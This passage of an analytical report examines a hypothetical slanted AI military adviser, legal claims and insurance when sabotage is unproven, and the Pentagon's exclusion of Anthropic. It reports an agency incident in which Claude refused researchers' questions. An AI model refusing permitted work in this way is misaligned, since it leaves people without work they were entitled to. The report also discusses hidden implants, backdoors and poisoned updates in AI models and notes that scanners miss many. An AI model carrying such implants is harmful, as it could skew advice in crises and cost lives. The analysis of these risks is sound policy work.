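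Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump afterwards announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

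Human involvement did not prevent the crisis in the invented case, because State A's staff read the adviser's recommendations and chose to follow several. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions must remain with humans. An incident channel with State B might have helped more, if State A had used it during the standoff to warn that its adviser might be faulty. But the warning would have revealed a weakness that State B might exploit.

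## Liability and procurement when intent is unproven

State A needs much less certainty to act against its suppliers than to retaliate against State D. Several kinds of legal claim don't depend on intent, and a ministry can usually stop buying a product without proving anything in court.

### Claims with and without intent

Laws differ between countries, but most legal systems have some version of the claims in the table, apart from the third, which is American.

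| Claim | What the claimant must show | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage (a crime) | Someone damaged or corrupted defence equipment | Intent to harm national defence |
| Fraud | The supplier made a false statement and the ministry relied on it | Knowledge that it was false, or indifference to whether it was true |
| False claim to the US government | The supplier billed for something it had misdescribed | Knowledge, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard |
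| Negligence | The supplier failed to take reasonable care, and this caused harm | None |
| Breach of contract | The system lacked something the contract promised | None |
| Product liability | A defect caused injury or damaged property | None |

Claims about intent also tend to need stronger evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and many US states require "clear and convincing" evidence of fraud. In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant only has to show that its version is more likely than not to be true.

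A ministry may still want to prove intent, because it could recover more money. Contracts often cap what a supplier must pay, but the cap usually doesn't protect a supplier that committed fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its loss. A developer could also be liable under the Act if it promised an impartial adviser, discovered an accidental slant, and kept sending bills without disclosing it. Even if it did nothing wrong in training, it would have known since the discovery that its promise was false.

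Breach of contract is usually the easiest claim for a ministry if the contract promised something a court can measure. Lawyers could argue for years about whether assessments were "high-quality", as a contract might promise. But suppose the contractor in the invented case had promised that the adviser's escalation rate would change by no more than five points when testers swapped one country's name for another's. State A could then rely on its replays, which showed a 23-point gap, without having to explain its cause.

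### The contractor defence and the EU directive

US military contractors have a defence against some design-defect claims. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about but the government did not.

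This defence protects contractors from lawsuits by people like Boyle's father. It doesn't give a ministry a claim or stop the government from suing for breach of contract. If State A had the same rule in the invented case and the families of drowned sailors sued the contractor, the contractor would struggle to meet the first condition, because the ministry probably specified the adviser's tasks and left the choice of training data to its suppliers. A contractor that had secretly added an implant would also fail the other two conditions. But because the duty to warn covers only known dangers, a contractor that didn't know about an accidental slant would not breach it, and contractors therefore have a reason not to test their models too thoroughly.

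Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, claimants must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not intent or carelessness. The directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems, except free open-source software supplied outside a business. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

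A ministry could not use the directive to recover the cost of a lost warship. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and loss of private data. But if the ministry had already compensated the sailors' families, it might be able to take over their claims where national law allows.

Suppose State A were an EU member and had bought its adviser after the directive took effect. The families could sue the domestic contractor as the manufacturer, even though the slant seems to come from State D's base model, because a manufacturer is also responsible for defective components. They would still have to persuade the court that slanted advice caused the sinking. The ministry staff's decision to follow the advice would not automatically excuse the contractor, because the directive does not let a third party's contribution reduce the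 manufacturer's liability.

### Insurance that depends on who did it

Insurance policies commonly exclude war, and some newer ones exclude certain cyberattacks by states. Whether the insurer pays may then depend on who caused the loss.

In June 2017, malware known as NotPetya spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It damaged about 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Merck's property insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. The New Jersey courts ruled for Merck. In 2023 the appeals court held that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a non-military company, whoever was behind it. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

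Attribution didn't decide Merck's claim, because the courts read an old clause narrowly. Insurers have since written clauses that make attribution matter more. Since March 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The policies must also set out how the parties will decide which state was responsible. Model clauses that London insurers published in 2021 gave most weight to whether the government of the country where the affected computers are located had blamed another state.

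Under such a clause, a public accusation by State A could cost its own contractor an insurance payment. Suppose the contractor in the invented case has a cyber policy that covers replacing the adviser. If State A blames State D, the insurer can cite the exclusion. If State A says nothing, the insurer would have to show state involvement some other way, which State A's reviewers haven't managed to do. If the slant was an accident, there was no attack to exclude, though the policy may not cover accidents either.

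Ordinary marine insurance excludes war losses regardless of how the fighting started, so the owner of the sunken ship would need separate war cover.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can exclude a supplier from its contracts without showing that any harm has happened. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the Pentagon can keep a supplier out of national security systems because of "supply chain risk". The law defines this as "the risk that an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Because the definition covers what an adversary may do, the Pentagon need not prove that anyone has tampered with anything.

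In 2026 the Pentagon applied this label to Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms forbade its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On 24 February 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to declare the company a supply chain risk or to force it to provide its services under a law meant for products essential to national security. Three days later, he and President Trump announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth issued formal designations on 3 March under section 3252 and a second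 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

In a four-page memo setting out the Pentagon's case, under secretary Emil Michael argued that the military would be relying on a black box that was controlled by a hostile company and might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also argued that Anthropic could alter or disable the model during a war, and said the company's leaders had questioned Claude's use during active military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the designation, makes a less dramatic argument that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. This is a reasonable worry, since a commander can't easily plan around a tool that may refuse an order.

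Anthropic replied that once it had delivered a model, it could not access, change or shut down that model, or see the Pentagon's prompts. The government did not dispute this. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new version before using it. Anthropic said it had set its limits because it thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and because the people who wrote existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It argued that the designation was punishment for its public statements.

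In court, the Pentagon changed its argument, now saying that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update. Judge Rita Lin noted that many other suppliers could do the same, and on 27 August she ruled the designation under section 3252 unlawful. She held that the law was aimed at covert acts and that the government had given no articulable reason to expect one from Anthropic. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand.

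On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The supplier's reasons made no difference to the majority. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that FASCSA required malicious intent too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a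 spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two courts also drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. As Lin pointed out, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, whereas Lin thought the government had wanted to make an example of a critic.

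Both rulings still stood in early December 2026. A permanent injunction blocks the designation under section 3252, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts under FASCSA. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the exclusion applies contract by contract, so a defence contractor may generally keep using Claude for unrelated work.

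Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

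The Pentagon never claimed to have found a slant or a backdoor in Claude, and an openly stated restriction is not an implant. But the D.C. Circuit's reading could make it easier to exclude the supplier of a slanted AI adviser, because the government would not have to prove malice. An accidental slant would be a harder case even under FASCSA, because "manipulate" suggests doing something to a product on purpose, as Anthropic did when it trained Claude to refuse.

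### Excluding a supplier on suspicion

The best argument for excluding suppliers on suspicion is that proof may never come. Scanners miss many implants, and a ministry that waits for a positive result will keep the best-hidden ones. The supplier often holds the evidence that could clear it, so the threat of exclusion gives it a reason to open its records. A wrongly excluded firm loses only money, whereas bad advice in a crisis can kill people. The D.C. Circuit reasoned this way in April, when it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

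But a rule that excludes the supplier of every slanted adviser might exclude mostly innocent firms. If 5% of slanted advisers have an implant, as in the earlier illustration, the rule would exclude 19 innocent firms for each guilty one. The financial harm can also be large. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

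Suspicion can also be a pretext for protectionism. A domestic firm gains when its government distrusts a foreign rival, and the firm may supply the reasons for that distrust. Booz Allen, for example, had a commercial interest in its findings about Chinese models. Only a handful of countries develop the most capable models, so if every government excluded foreign models on suspicion, most countries would have few or none to choose from.

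A ban can also deprive a government of good models. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and within weeks of the designations other parts of the government were discussing how to use the company's new model, Mythos. Jensen and colleagues found that models nobody has tampered with also tend to treat countries differently, so a ministry that drops a slanted model may well replace it with another slanted one.

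A government that excludes suppliers for stating their limits may encourage others to hide theirs. In *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Varona (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without enough protection would also count as a supply chain risk. A saboteur could avoid exclusion on these grounds by agreeing to every term in the contract.

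These objections apply mainly to broad bans. A ministry usually needs no special legal power to stop using one adviser for one sensitive job, and doing so causes much less damage if the ministry is wrong. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

### Replacing the adviser in the invented case

State A knows that its adviser is slanted, but not why. It could try to repair the adviser with new instructions or further training, which might be enough if the slant came from biased data but might only hide an implant. State A therefore has to decide whether the risk of an implant justifies replacing the adviser.

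Suppose that keeping a compromised adviser would cost four times as much as wrongly dropping a sound one. By the same formula as for retaliation, the threshold is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4} = 20\%$$

The two reviewers put the probability of an implant at 24% and 60%, so both should recommend replacing the adviser, even though they disagree about whether an implant is likely.

This is a close call for the first reviewer, whose estimate is 24%. If keeping a compromised adviser cost only three times as much, the threshold would rise from 20% to 25%, above that estimate. If slants from biased data faded in exercises twice as often as the reviewers assumed, the estimate would drop to 16%, below the 20% threshold. The colleague's recommendation is much less sensitive to these assumptions.

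The calculation also assumes the replacement is clean. If the replacement had a 5% chance of containing an equally harmful implant, the threshold for switching would rise to 24%. State A would therefore want to test several candidates first. It would also need a different base model, since State D's base model already had most of the slant before the contractor fine-tuned it.

### Suing over the implant

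A civil claim that depends on an implant needs a probability of more than 50% that the implant exists and that the defendant was responsible for it. The claim fails on the first reviewer's estimate. On the colleague's estimate of 60%, it could succeed against the developer only if State A were more than 83% sure that the developer was responsible for any implant, because 0.60 × 0.83 is about 0.50. A claim against the contractor would be even harder to prove, since the slant was already in the base model.

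The 60% would be hard to defend in court because it depends on the colleague's 20% prior, and the developer's lawyers would ask what evidence supported the prior. Courts are also often reluctant to hold a defendant liable on general statistics alone.

Even a claim that doesn't require proof of an implant could fail on causation. In the replays, the adviser recommended escalation against State B in 68% of cases and against State C in 45%. If a sound adviser would have treated State B as this one treated State C, it would still have made about two-thirds (45/68) of the recommendations to escalate against State B. The developer could then argue that the slant probably didn't cause the recommendation that led to the sinking.

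State A would do better to rely on the particular prompt behind that recommendation. If its ten replays always produced advice to escalate against State B and never against State C, the overall average would matter much less. State A would still have to show that its staff would have acted differently given different advice.

### Contract terms that shift the burden

State A could have avoided some of these difficulties by negotiating better terms before the crisis. Useful terms would include:

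- A measurable promise of even-handedness, with a fixed payment if the system breaks it, whatever the cause.
- A duty to keep training data, checkpoints and the names of any models that wrote or graded the training examples, for several years.
- A duty to help with a review, including by letting independent experts search the training data on the supplier's premises.
- A duty to report any slant that the supplier discovers after delivery.
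- A rule that if the supplier can't or won't produce the records, reviewers and courts may presume that the fault lies with the supplier.

The contractor would also need to get the same promises from the developer in State D. Otherwise the contractor would owe State A records that it had no right to demand.

A duty to keep records also makes missing records more informative. Suppose, with made-up figures, that without such a duty 60% of developers with no implant to hide and 90% of those with one would refuse to share their training data. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would raise the first reviewer's estimate from 24% to about 32%. With a clear contractual duty, perhaps 5% of developers with no implant and 50% of those with one would fail to produce the records. The likelihood ratio would then be 10, and the estimate would rise from 24% to about 76%.

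An employee who added an implant might also have deleted the records without the company's knowledge. Missing records would then be good evidence of an implant but weak evidence that the company intended it. The presumption in the contract would still make the company pay for the loss, which seems fair because the company could supervise its employee better than State A could.

Suppliers may refuse such terms or charge more for them. A large developer with millions of other customers may not need a ministry's business, and a small one may be unable to afford years of storage and a promise to pay for slants it didn't intend. If only a few firms accept the terms, State A may have to choose between a better model with poor records and a weaker one that its reviewers could investigate after a crisis.
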